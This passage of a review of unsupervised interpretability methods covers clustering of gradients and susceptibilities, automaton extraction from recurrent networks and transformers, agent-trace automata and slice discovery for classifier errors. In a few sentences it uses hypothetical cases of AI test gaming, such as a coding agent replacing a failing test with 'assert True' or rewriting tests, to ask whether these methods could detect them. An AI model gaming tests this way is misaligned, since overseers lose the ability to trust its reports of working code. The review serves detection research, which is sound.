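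The main experiment used Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, on 780,000 pairs of context and token, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of The Pile. The algorithm found 510 clusters. A language model described the clusters, and the researchers checked its descriptions. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the items.

The clusters group tokens by function. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones, while "will", "must" and "should" share a cluster. Some clusters form sequences, such as the opening bracket of an HTML tag, the tag's name and the closing bracket. Others reflect quirks of the dataset, such as the comma after "ECT" in lists of email addresses from the energy company Enron.

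Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters against another method by looking for matching SAE features. No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used features from three layers of Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on the cluster's token, compared with the surrounding tokens, in at least 80% of the sampled texts. 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Most matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so the matches are fairly specific.

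The unmatched half of the clusters includes auxiliary verbs after a subject, prepositions after passive verbs, the slash in dates, and "he" and "his" after a reference to a man. These are familiar patterns of grammar and formatting, so the list gives little reason to think that the unmatched half contains patterns SAEs miss or is the natural place to look for new behaviours.

The lack of a match also doesn't show that these clusters are noise, since most of them are easy to describe. Many of the failures may be due to the matching test, which compares two different models and requires one feature to cover nearly the whole cluster. A cluster of assorted prepositions would fail if the SAE had a separate feature for each preposition. Gordon and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several SAE features are usually active on a token, while each token belongs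 to at most one cluster.

Two further tests examine how much of the structure is real. In the first, the researchers measured the conductance of the Pythia-14M clusters using susceptibilities from larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets of items. This is good evidence that the clusters are not specific to one model. It is weaker evidence about what the clusters mean, because all the models learned from the same text, and a cluster built around a single token might well have low conductance in any of them.

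The other test replaced the sampling procedure with random noise in the weights, which ignores the loss. This cruder measure still produced 288 clusters, but they were smaller, averaging 567 items compared with 976. They also contained a narrower range of tokens and did not separate opening from closing quotation marks. So the sampling procedure improves the clusters, but the number of clusters is a poor measure of their quality.

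If any of the 510 clusters contains a new behaviour, it is more likely to be a cluster that is hard to describe. Cluster 84 is listed without a description, and it would take an experiment to find out what it is, as it would for the clusters that Dalvi and colleagues' annotators could not interpret.

### Fewer clusters in larger models

Larger models can do more, so one might expect them to have more clusters. Gordon and colleagues found the opposite:

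| Parameters in the Pythia model | Clusters | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

Most of the patterns found in the larger models had already appeared in Pythia-14M. The larger models probably have at least as much structure, but it may be harder to find. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder with more parameters, distances become noisier with more components, and groups become more diffuse when a model responds to more patterns. They think recovering more patterns may require dictionary learning on the susceptibility vectors.

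If these explanations are right, the method becomes less sensitive as models become more capable, and unanticipated behaviours are most likely to matter in capable models. The method also needs a lot of computation. Each run took up to five days on 16 to 40 high-end graphics processors, for models that are tiny by current standards, and the paper notes that nobody has yet demonstrated the approach at frontier scale.

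### Gradient Atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applies dictionary learning directly to the gradients of a larger model. It groups whole training documents instead of single tokens, so the groups show what a set of training examples teaches a model. A document can also belong to several groups.

Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses by training an add-on with 2.2 million parameters. Rosser then computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the add-on's parameters for each document. Some directions in parameter space affect the loss far more than others and would dominate any comparison of these gradients. Rosser therefore kept the 50 main directions for each of the add-on's 136 modules and divided each gradient's component along a direction by the square root of the curvature there. This left 6,800 numbers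 per document. Rosser then used dictionary learning to describe each document as a sum of a few "atoms" from a set of 500.

Rosser measured each atom's coherence by averaging the cosine similarity between the original gradients of its 20 most strongly associated documents. Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5, and 43 scored above 0.1. Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures. The five clearest atoms were short factual questions, grammar editing, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories.

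The abstract also lists refusal among the clearest atoms. The two refusal atoms, ranked 14th and 38th, capture the model's tendency to reply "Please provide the input" when an instruction refers to a text that the user has left out. They have nothing to do with declining harmful requests, as the word "refusal" might suggest.

An atom is a direction in parameter space, so it is possible to add it to the model's weights and see what changes. Rosser did this for five atoms, in both directions and at several strengths, and counted how often the behaviour occurred on 100 test questions:

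| Behaviour | Coherence | Unmodified model | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

This evidence comes from outside the grouping, and it is fairly strong for bulleted lists, where the rate nearly tripled. The reductions are harder to interpret, because any large enough change to the weights damages the model in general. For example, the yes/no atom made the model's answers incoherent at high strengths, which would by itself stop them from beginning with "yes" or "no".

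The results also suggest that coherence is a poor guide to which atoms matter. The bulleted-list atom had by far the largest positive effect but ranked only 41st, so someone who read only the top ten would have missed it. All five behaviours, like the other atoms near the top of the ranking, are familiar ones that the instruction data contained by design. Rosser acknowledges that 5,000 documents may not cover rare behaviours.

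### Loss changes during training

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) mainly challenges the assumption that each prediction uses one skill. Its method, POLCA, compares how the loss on each token changed over training. Tokens that depend on the same skill should improve at the same time, but if a token depends on two skills, its loss curve blends the two improvements. POLCA therefore splits each change in loss by the direction in which the parameters moved.

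Between two saved versions of the model, with parameters θ<sub>t</sub> and θ<sub>t+1</sub>, the change in the loss on item *x* due to movement along a direction *b* is approximately

⟨*b*, ∇*L*(*x*; θ<sub>t</sub>)⟩ × ⟨*b*, θ<sub>t+1</sub> − θ<sub>t</sub>⟩

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the gradient for a token is (−3, 1) and the parameters move by (0.1, 0.2). Movement along the first axis lowers the loss by 0.3 and movement along the second raises it by 0.2. The ordinary loss curve shows only a fall of 0.1.

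POLCA uses the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature at various points in training. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues add up the changes over time and cluster the resulting curves with HDBSCAN. Since they cluster each direction separately, a token can be in different groups for different skills.

They first tested this on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves mostly recovered the position of each digit in the answer, but not whether the digit involved a carry. Carries made up at most 51.4% of the items in any cluster, compared with 97.3% with POLCA. POLCA clusters the data once per direction, which gives it many more chances to produce one nearly pure cluster. But a cluster with 90% carries already appeared in the second direction, so this advantage probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

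They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved the opposite way from similar phrases in lists.

These are again known categories, but the labelling procedure made that likely. Although the grouping needed no hypothesis, the labelling favoured grammatical categories. Kangaslahti and colleagues generated the labels automatically from parts of speech, refined them by hand, and used "simple" labels to decide which directions to consider. A group with a more unusual basis would not have had a simple label.

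POLCA also needs many saved versions of the model from throughout training, which usually only the developer has. The computation needed to find the directions is another obstacle for large models, although the researchers expect that directions that are easier to compute would work nearly as well.

### Safety-relevant behaviour in large models

None of the groups that these papers highlight is an unanticipated safety-relevant behaviour. This is only weak evidence against the methods, because most of the models were too small to have such behaviours. A model with 14 million parameters, for example, does not deceive users or tamper with tests.

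The choice of items is a more serious problem. Apart from Gradient Atoms, every method here groups tokens from existing documents, and the quanta method keeps only those that the model predicted correctly and with confidence. The groups therefore describe what the model has learned about text, but the text a misbehaving model produces may differ from anything in the documents. Researchers could compute the same gradients or susceptibilities on a model's own outputs without changing the formulas, and that seems a more promising use of them.

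Compute and storage are less of an obstacle for gradients than for susceptibilities. Random projections keep the vectors to a manageable size, and Rosser computed gradients for 5,000 documents in under three minutes on eight GPUs, though only for the 2.2 million parameters in the add-on.

These methods might help safety researchers mainly by separating outputs that look alike but have different causes. A model might give a correct answer because it worked it out or because it recognised the question from a test, and an ideal method would put the two cases in different groups. The evidence so far is mixed. Susceptibilities separate two uses of the same symbol, but a reader can already tell them apart from the surrounding text. Marks and colleagues examined two clusters in detail, and each grouped together predictions of the same kind that came from different mechanisms.

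Single tokens may also be too small a unit to group. Suppose a coding agent replaces a failing test with `assert True`. The reasons for predicting "True" after "assert" are probably about the same as in any other Python program, so a method would put the token in a group about Python syntax. The edit is a problem because of what the agent was asked to do and what the test was for. A method would have to compare whole actions or conversations to detect that.

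## Grouping hidden states to recover modes and rules

An analysis can go beyond single tokens by tracking how a model moves from one internal state to the next. The sequence of states may reveal a behavioural mode, which is a stretch of activity in which the model follows one strategy. For example, a coding agent that reads files for twenty steps and then starts editing has switched modes. The sequence may also reveal a latent rule, which is a compact procedure that reproduces the model's outputs.

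Members of a cluster only have to be alike. A mode also has to last for some time, and a rule has to predict what happens next. A person can check whether a rule is wrong by working through it by hand on a new input and comparing the answer with the model's. A cluster alone can't be checked this way.

### Reading a rule off a recurrent network

Most work on extracting rules concerns recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol *x*<sub>t</sub>, the network computes a new hidden state from that symbol and the previous hidden state, *h*<sub>t</sub> = *f*(*h*<sub>t−1</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>). The hidden state is a list of numbers, and it is the network's only record of what it has read.

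A finite automaton does the same with a limited number of states. It has a start state, an output for each state, and a table of transitions that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. The clustering hypothesis is the assumption that a trained network's hidden states form clusters, each of which plays the part of one automaton state. If so, the automaton can be extracted in five steps:

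1. Run the network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Cluster the hidden states, usually with k-means.
3. Treat each cluster as an automaton state. The start state is the cluster that contains the network's initial hidden state, and each state's output is the network's most common output in that cluster.
4. For each state and symbol, find the clusters the network moves to next and keep the most common one.
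5. Minimise the automaton by merging states that give the same outputs whatever symbols follow.

Take a network that tracks whether a string has an even number of 1s. Suppose its hidden state is a single number, close to 0.9 when the count so far is even and close to −0.9 when it is odd. On the string 1011, the hidden state starts near 0.9 and moves to about −0.9, −0.9, 0.9 and −0.9. With K = 2, k-means finds the two clusters, and the majority votes give four transitions:

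| State | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd | "even" |
| Odd | Odd | Even | "odd" |

This automaton makes a prediction for every string, including those far longer than any in the data. With K = 4, k-means might split each cluster by whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1. This is harmless because the two halves of "Even" behave identically from then on, so minimisation merges them. With K = 1, the automaton has a single state and gives every string the same answer.

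van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a real network with 100 hidden units on this task, using all strings of up to 10 symbols. It went on to solve strings of 10,000 symbols. They extracted automata throughout training by treating hidden states that coincided as one state. At first the automaton was a tree with a separate branch for every string, which amounts to memorisation. Then states began to merge, and once the automaton became finite, the network gave correct answers at every length. The final automaton still had far more than two states, but it minimised to exactly the two in the table. So the number of groups in a network's hidden states can greatly overstate the number of things it needs to distinguish.

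### Tests with a known rule

The standard test uses the Tomita grammars, seven simple rules for strings of two symbols. One allows any string without three 0s in a row, and another requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained ten networks on each grammar and extracted an automaton from each network with every K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 attempts per grammar. On average, 75% of attempts produced an automaton that classified every test string correctly, ranging from 50% on the third grammar to 100% on the first.

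Many of the failures came from small values of K. The third grammar needs five states, so K = 3 and K = 4 could not have worked. When one cluster covers two true states, the same symbol seems to lead to different places at different times, and the majority vote discards one of them. John Kolen had earlier objected that this could happen with any clustering, because hidden states that start close together may later diverge. In these experiments, a large enough K mostly solved the problem.

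An automaton extracted from a network can be more accurate than the network itself. On the grammar that forbids three 0s in a row, one network classified fewer than 1% of 200-symbol strings correctly, while the automaton extracted from it classified all of them correctly. This helps someone who wants to recover the intended rule, but it hides the network's mistakes from someone looking for misbehaviour.

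The majority vote could also remove a rare behaviour. If the network moves from a state to A 997 times and to B three times, the automaton records only A. It records the moves to B only if the clustering has put the hidden states that lead to B in their own cluster.

The second detail is that some automata had more states than the grammar required. Wang and colleagues had left strings shorter than three symbols out of the training data, and the extra states made the automata reject such strings. If the networks also reject them, which would be easy to check, this is a small finding that the researchers weren't looking for, because the networks learned an accident of the training data as part of the rule. The other results in these tests recover rules that were already known, as the tests were designed to do.

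### State merging and k-means

In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) avoid choosing K. They start with a tree that has one state for each prefix of the sample strings. They then merge two states if the network gives the same output for both and their hidden states have a cosine similarity above 0.99. Finally, they minimise the resulting automaton.

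With 300 sample strings, this method and k-means both recovered the first six Tomita languages perfectly. On the seventh, the merged automata were 99.62% accurate on average, and three of five runs found exactly the correct automaton. k-means was 57.35% accurate and produced an automaton with a single state. K was 20, far more clusters than the language needs, so the failure was not due to a small K. With a different type of network, however, Wang and colleagues used k-means to recover this language in at least half of their attempts.

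The similarity threshold can also be too loose. On one language, a threshold of 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A very strict threshold left many redundant states, but minimisation removed these. As with K, starting with too many states is safer than starting with too few.

Longer training can also make a network's rule easier to extract, even when it doesn't change the network's outputs. Merrill and Tsilivis compared one network after 2 and after 20 passes through its training data. It was 100% accurate both times, but extracting the right automaton from the later version took far fewer sample strings.

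### How often do clusters match the true states?

*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of the clustering hypothesis. It covers 1,350 recurrent networks, all at least 80% accurate, trained on 59 languages with known automata. The researchers ran each network alongside the true automaton and labelled every hidden state with the automaton state it should correspond to.

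They scored each cluster by its ambiguity, the entropy of the true states within it:

−Σ *p*<sub>q</sub> log<sub>n</sub> *p*<sub>q</sub>

Here *p*<sub>q</sub> is the share of the cluster that belongs to true state *q*, and *n* is the number of true states. The score is 0 if the whole cluster belongs to one true state and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them. With four true states, a cluster split evenly between two of them scores 0.5. A clustering is perfect if every cluster scores 0.

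| Method | Average number of clusters | Networks with a perfect clustering |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, K = *n* | 8.5 | 49 (4%) |
| k-means, K = 2*n* | 16 | 209 (15%) |
| k-means, K = 4*n* | 33 | 432 (32%) |
| k-means, K = 8*n* | 67 | 783 (58%) |
| DBSCAN, a density-based method, at its best setting | 99 | 639 (47%) |
| Mean shift, another density-based method, at its finest setting | 391 | 1,331 (99%) |

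The low ambiguity in the last row may mean that mean shift hardly grouped anything. It divided about 2,500 hidden states into an average of 391 clusters, and into more than 1,400 in some networks. Ambiguity is always zero when every item has its own cluster.

The first row is the most informative. Even with the right number of clusters, k-means matched the true states in only 4% of the networks, while a simple classifier given the true labels separated them perfectly in 91%. The hidden states usually contain the distinctions that the rule needs, but k-means often groups them by other, more prominent differences.

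The hypothesis also fits some networks better than others. Ambiguity fell as networks became more accurate during training. It was lowest for gated recurrent units, a type of network that learns how much of its old state to keep, and highest for simple networks whose hidden values have no upper limit. With K = 8*n*, the average ambiguity was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. Muškardin and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the hypothesis alone in safety-critical applications such as autonomous driving.

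Outside such tests, researchers don't know *n* or the true states, so they can't compute the ambiguity. They can still run the extracted automaton and the network on new strings and count how often the two disagree. This check needs no labels and is the main practical advantage of a rule over a cluster, but it only reveals disagreements on the strings tested.

### Modes in the mountain-car task

Reinforcement learning trains a network, called a policy, to choose actions that earn reward. In the mountain-car task, a car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right. If it lacks the energy to get there directly, it must first roll up the left hill to gain speed. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) looked for modes in a policy trained on this task. The policy lost one point per time step and gained 100 for reaching the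 goal, so a higher score meant a faster trip.

They ran the policy from 100 starting combinations of position and speed and recorded 64 activations at every step. They compressed these to 13 numbers, cut each run into segments wherever its path through the 13-dimensional space turned sharply, and clustered the segments by density. This gave 42 clusters, while clustering without the compression gave 17 broader ones, several of which mixed acceleration to the left with acceleration to the right. They preferred the 42 clusters partly because they found them easier to make sense of, which is reasonable but means their expectations could have influenced the choice.

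Remman and Lekkas then examined the region where the car has barely enough energy, or slightly too little, to reach the goal directly. In one cluster the car accelerated to the right, apparently to climb straight to the goal. But in one run that began in this cluster, the car had to turn back before reaching it. They suggested that the policy had misunderstood its environment and attempted a climb the car could not complete.

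To test this, they restarted the car from the same point and forced it to accelerate left on the first step only. The score rose from 17 to 22, so the car arrived five steps sooner. In a second cluster, the policy seemed to be switching direction. Forcing the car to the right for the first three steps of one run raised the score from 37 to 41.

These interventions are good evidence that the policy chose badly at two starting points. They are weaker evidence of a misunderstanding, because a policy that was imprecise near the boundary would make the same mistakes. They also don't show that the clusters are modes. Of two runs that began in the second cluster, one went straight up the right-hand hill and the other went left first, so knowing the cluster was not enough to predict what came next.

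The poor choices count as an unsought finding, since suboptimal action is a familiar category. The clusters may not have been needed to find them. The researchers used their knowledge of the task to decide where to look, and they concede that in such a simple environment this knowledge alone could have revealed the problem.

### Rules in transformers

Current language models are transformers, which can use every symbol read so far at each position instead of passing a single hidden state from one symbol to the next. This makes it less clear what to cluster. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first approximates the transformer with a system that has a running state, then extracts an automaton from that system. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) argues against using a recurrent network as a stand-in, because the automaton then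 matches the stand-in's states rather than the transformer's. It instead tests the transformer on chosen strings and corrects the automaton whenever their outputs differ.

Evidence that transformers form cleanly separated internal states is mixed. Van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging of hidden states in a small transformer trained on modular subtraction, although its attention patterns did merge. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), transformers learned two simple languages perfectly and kept the automaton states separate. On a third language, the best accuracy was 98.3%, and the representations of different states were intermixed. A model can therefore be nearly always right without forming the clusters that the extraction recipe needs.

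Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, report a stronger positive result. They trained transformers to combine a series of operations and write down the running result, one of 60 possibilities, after each operation. Prompts activated nearly the same late-layer neurons when they led to the same result, and almost entirely different ones when they led to different results. However, the researchers sorted the neurons using transition rules they already knew, so they were confirming a known rule rather than discovering a new one.

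The automaton is also an incomplete description of the model. It works equally well on sequences of any length, but the transformer, trained on sequences of up to 20 operations, fell from 99% accuracy at length 20 to 53% at length 23 and zero at length 30. Someone relying on the automaton would therefore have wrongly expected the model to succeed on longer sequences.

An automaton is sometimes a poor way to describe the rule a model follows. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studies a small transformer trained on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The transformer's predictions closely matched a weighted combination of the last eight observations. With three possible observations, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible sequences of eight, so an automaton might need thousands of states to express this simple rule.

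Work on larger models has mostly found modes. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) clusters the steps of models' written reasoning and estimates how likely each cluster is to follow another. Clusters that set up the problem tend to come first and clusters that combine the results tend to come last, as most people would have expected. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, model how hidden states change from sentence to sentence in eight language models and find four regimes. They hope to predict when a model will enter a misaligned state, but the 40 dimensions they keep account for only about half of the variation.

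### Automata from agents' actions

For language-model agents, researchers have so far had more success with logs of actions than with hidden states. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) labels each step by its type, such as a search or an edit, and uses the most recent label as the automaton's state. The resulting automata had 7 to 43 states across twelve datasets.

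On five datasets, knowing the current state of these automata reduced the average uncertainty about the next action from 2.44 bits to 0.93. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish failed runs from successful ones, using features such as how often a run visited each state and how surprising its transitions were. The best classifier ranked a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time. This step is supervised because it needs labelled outcomes.

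The automata reveal less about the model itself. A single automaton built from the logs of four language models could fully reproduce each model's runs, which suggests that the structure comes mainly from the tools and tasks. The method also drops most transitions that occur only once. This keeps the automaton simple, but a rare behaviour might first appear as one of these transitions.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recovering hidden states from logs. A language model names categories for the agent's actions and for the responses it receives. An algorithm then merges points in different runs if what follows them is statistically similar. Two identical actions can therefore count as different states if different steps tend to follow them. In a trial with security-testing agents, the resulting diagrams showed loops, branch points and agents that kept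 exploring after they had what they needed.

The diagrams also helped a much smaller model do the task. It succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts when a program tracked the model's place in the diagram and suggested one step at a time, compared with 1 of 60 without help. Fixed written advice drawn from the same diagrams led to at most 13 successes. These results suggest that the states capture something useful about how to do the task, though not necessarily why the original agent acted as it did.

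Both methods depend heavily on the labels. If the label "edit a file" covers both program code and tests, an agent that rewrites a failing test can follow the same path through the automaton as one that fixes the bug.

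## Grouping a model's errors, and what people make of the groups

When a task has known right answers, researchers can limit the grouping to inputs that a model gets wrong. A slice is a subset of inputs that share a describable property and on which the model does worse than average, such as photographs of stop signs in snow. Slice discovery methods look for such subsets without a list of properties to check. This search is less open-ended than the ones described so far, because someone has already decided what counts as an error. However, anyone can test whether the model does worse on a slice by measuring its accuracy on more inputs of that kind.

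### Unknown unknowns

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) defines an unknown unknown as an input on which a classifier is confident and wrong. Sorting inputs by confidence helps find known unknowns, which are errors made with low confidence, but not unknown unknowns, because their scores are as high as those of correct answers.

Suppose every dog in the training data is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour then separates the two classes perfectly. A classifier that relies on colour shows Clever Hans behaviour, and will classify a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

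The method looks for such errors among inputs that the classifier confidently assigned to one class, such as "cat". It needs no access to the classifier's internals or training data, but a person has to supply the true label of each input it selects, up to a fixed number of inputs.

The first stage divides the inputs into regions, each defined by a pattern that also serves as its description. A pattern is a combination of simple conditions, such as "contains the word *long* and not the word *boring*". The algorithm starts from a long list of candidate patterns. A pattern scores well if it is short and its inputs resemble each other, in both their features and the classifier's confidence, more than they resemble the inputs of other patterns. At each step, the algorithm adds the pattern with the best balance between its score and the number of new inputs it covers, until every input is covered.

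The second stage decides which region to sample next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. After one query in each region, the algorithm picks the region *i* with the highest value of

*ū*<sub>i</sub> + √(2 log *n* / *n*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *ū*<sub>i</sub> is the average reward from the region so far, *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of queries made there, and *n* is the total number of queries. An unknown unknown earns a reward of 1, minus a charge for the labelling. The second term favours regions that the algorithm has rarely queried. Ignoring the charge, suppose 10 queries in region A found 6 unknown unknowns and 2 queries in region B found 1. A's value is 0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30 and B's is 0.5 + 1.58 = 2.08, so the next query goes to B, although A has the higher average reward.

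The algorithm never samples the same input twice, so a region can also run out of errors. The algorithm therefore gives older results less weight, multiplying each one by the number of inputs left in the region now divided by the number left when that result was obtained.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on a classifier trained only on black dogs and non-black cats. The algorithm sampled regions of white chihuahuas and brown dogs much more often than a region of white cats. The researchers had created these errors by leaving non-black dogs out of the training data, so they knew what the method should find. They assume that errors are concentrated in certain regions and that the available features can describe those regions. If either assumption fails, the method has no advantage over picking inputs at random.

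### Domino

Because a photograph doesn't come with a list of features such as "white" and "dog", *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) works with embeddings, in three steps.

1. Embed the images with a model such as CLIP, which places images and texts in the same space, so that a photograph lands near a sentence describing it.
2. Fit a mixture model to the embeddings, the true labels and the classifier's predictions together. Keep the slices where predictions and labels differ most.
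3. Average the embeddings in each slice and subtract the average for the slice's most common class. From a list of thousands of phrases, choose the one whose embedding best matches the result.

The second step is what makes this a search for errors. An image with embedding *z*, label *y* and prediction *ŷ* belongs to slice *j* with a probability proportional to

*P*(*j*) × *P*(*z*|*j*) × *P*(*y*|*j*)<sup>γ</sup> × *P*(*ŷ*|*j*)<sup>γ</sup>

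A classifier might label a photograph of an empty sky "bird". Suppose two slices are equally common, with slice A containing mostly skies that the classifier got right and slice B mostly false alarms. The photograph's embedding is four times as likely under A as under B. Neither slice contains any birds, so the true label makes no difference. The prediction "bird" has a probability of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B. With γ = 0, the photograph has an 80% probability of belonging to A. With γ = 1, the odds of A to B become 0.8 × 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.9, so it has a 69% probability of belonging to B. A higher γ gives slices with more uniform errors but less uniform content.

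Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a classifier and at least one known slice, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

On photographs, CLIP embeddings did nearly 15 percentage points better than the classifier's own activations, even though CLIP carries no information about how the classifier works. The gap was much smaller when a misleading cue caused the errors. A classifier that relies on a cue has to represent it somewhere, so its activations are more useful for grouping those errors.

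### Methods scored on known groups

To score a slice discovery method, you need to know which slices exist. Eyuboglu and colleagues took theirs from existing annotations, such as the 40 attributes labelled in a collection of celebrity photographs. They chose an attribute and altered the training data so that a classifier would do badly on a group defined by it. They did this by making the attribute rare, tying it to the class or adding wrong labels. A method succeeded if it recovered that group.

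Checking whether a method recovers a chosen, annotated slice is circular as a test of discovery, because the methods are meant to find groups that nobody has annotated. A method that missed the chosen slice but found a different, real weakness would be marked as failing. Eyuboglu and colleagues recognised this and added simulated classifiers whose errors outside the chosen slice were random. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but leaves no unexpected weakness to find.

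Recent papers still test methods on errors that are already known. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method outperforms others at uncovering "well-known biases". For language models, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tests whether prompting or clustering can recover failure patterns that the researchers had already established.

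In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) use SpotCheck to address part of the problem. SpotCheck is a test in which the researchers know the classifier's every weakness. It generates simple pictures of coloured shapes and trains a classifier to detect whether a picture contains a square. Each blind spot is a combination of features, such as a square and a circle, and training pictures with that combination have the wrong label. The researchers then check that the classifier fails on the blind spots and almost nowhere else.

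A returned group belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's pictures do. A method has found a blind spot if the groups belonging to it together contain at least 80% of its pictures. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to none. Only the discovery rate can be estimated on photographs, because nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's weaknesses. For the photograph experiments, Plumb and colleagues planted blind spots in classifiers trained on COCO, a large set of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

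| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Even with the easier thresholds, every method found far fewer blind spots in photographs. The methods also did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, often because they merged two or more into one group. In photographs, they all did worse on narrower blind spots, such as elephants with people, than on broader ones, such as zebras in general.

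PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced, compresses a classifier's activations to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and fits a mixture model. It ranks the resulting groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A group of five images that the classifier always gets wrong scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a group of 200 with 40 errors scores 0.2 × 40 = 8. A rare but total failure can therefore rank below a milder, more common weakness, and people who read only the top few groups may miss it.

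### Fifteen people read the slices

Neither evaluation shows whether people draw the right conclusion from a slice. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They used a classifier trained on COCO photographs and planted no errors.

The study used five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each, it took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and, for comparison, four sets of randomly chosen errors, giving 40 slices and 20 random sets in total. The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 of these 60 groups without knowing where they came from, and three people saw each group.

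For each slice, a participant looked at 20 images with the errors marked and described a group on which the classifier does badly. The participant then selected the images that matched the description. This produced 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the same object by how well they fitted the description. They went through the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. They called the hypothesis correct if the classifier's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the object. They excluded 44 hypotheses for which they could not find at least 15 matching photographs, which left 136. The excluded hypotheses probably include many about rare situations, which are the hardest to check and perhaps the most likely to reveal something new.

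The result depends on how the photographs are picked, so Johnson and colleagues repeated the check in two other ways. One compared the matching photographs with all photographs of the object, and the other made the same comparison but also changed how CLIP ranked the photographs.

| Source of the images | Images matching the description, out of 20 | Hypotheses correct | Range over the three checks |
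|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53–89% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41–67% |
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20–48% |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant in all three checks, while PlaneSpot's was not significant in any. The comparison may favour Domino because it uses CLIP to form its slices, and the researchers also used CLIP to select the photographs they looked at. These photographs came from the same pool that the algorithms had sorted, so some may have been in the slice.

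This is still some of the better evidence that grouping can reveal errors nobody had planted. Poor performance on a describable subset is a familiar kind of problem, so a correct hypothesis counts as an unsought finding if nobody had already documented that weakness. But more than a third of the guesses based on randomly chosen errors were also correct, so someone without a slice discovery tool can learn a fair amount by reading a sample of mistakes.

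### Coherent but wrong

Earlier evaluations had often treated a slice as useful if one description fitted most of its images. Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between how many of a slice's images matched a hypothesis and whether the hypothesis was correct (rank correlation 0.06). Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the algorithms' slices. With fewer than 90 hypotheses, the study could have missed a weak link, but a strong one is unlikely.

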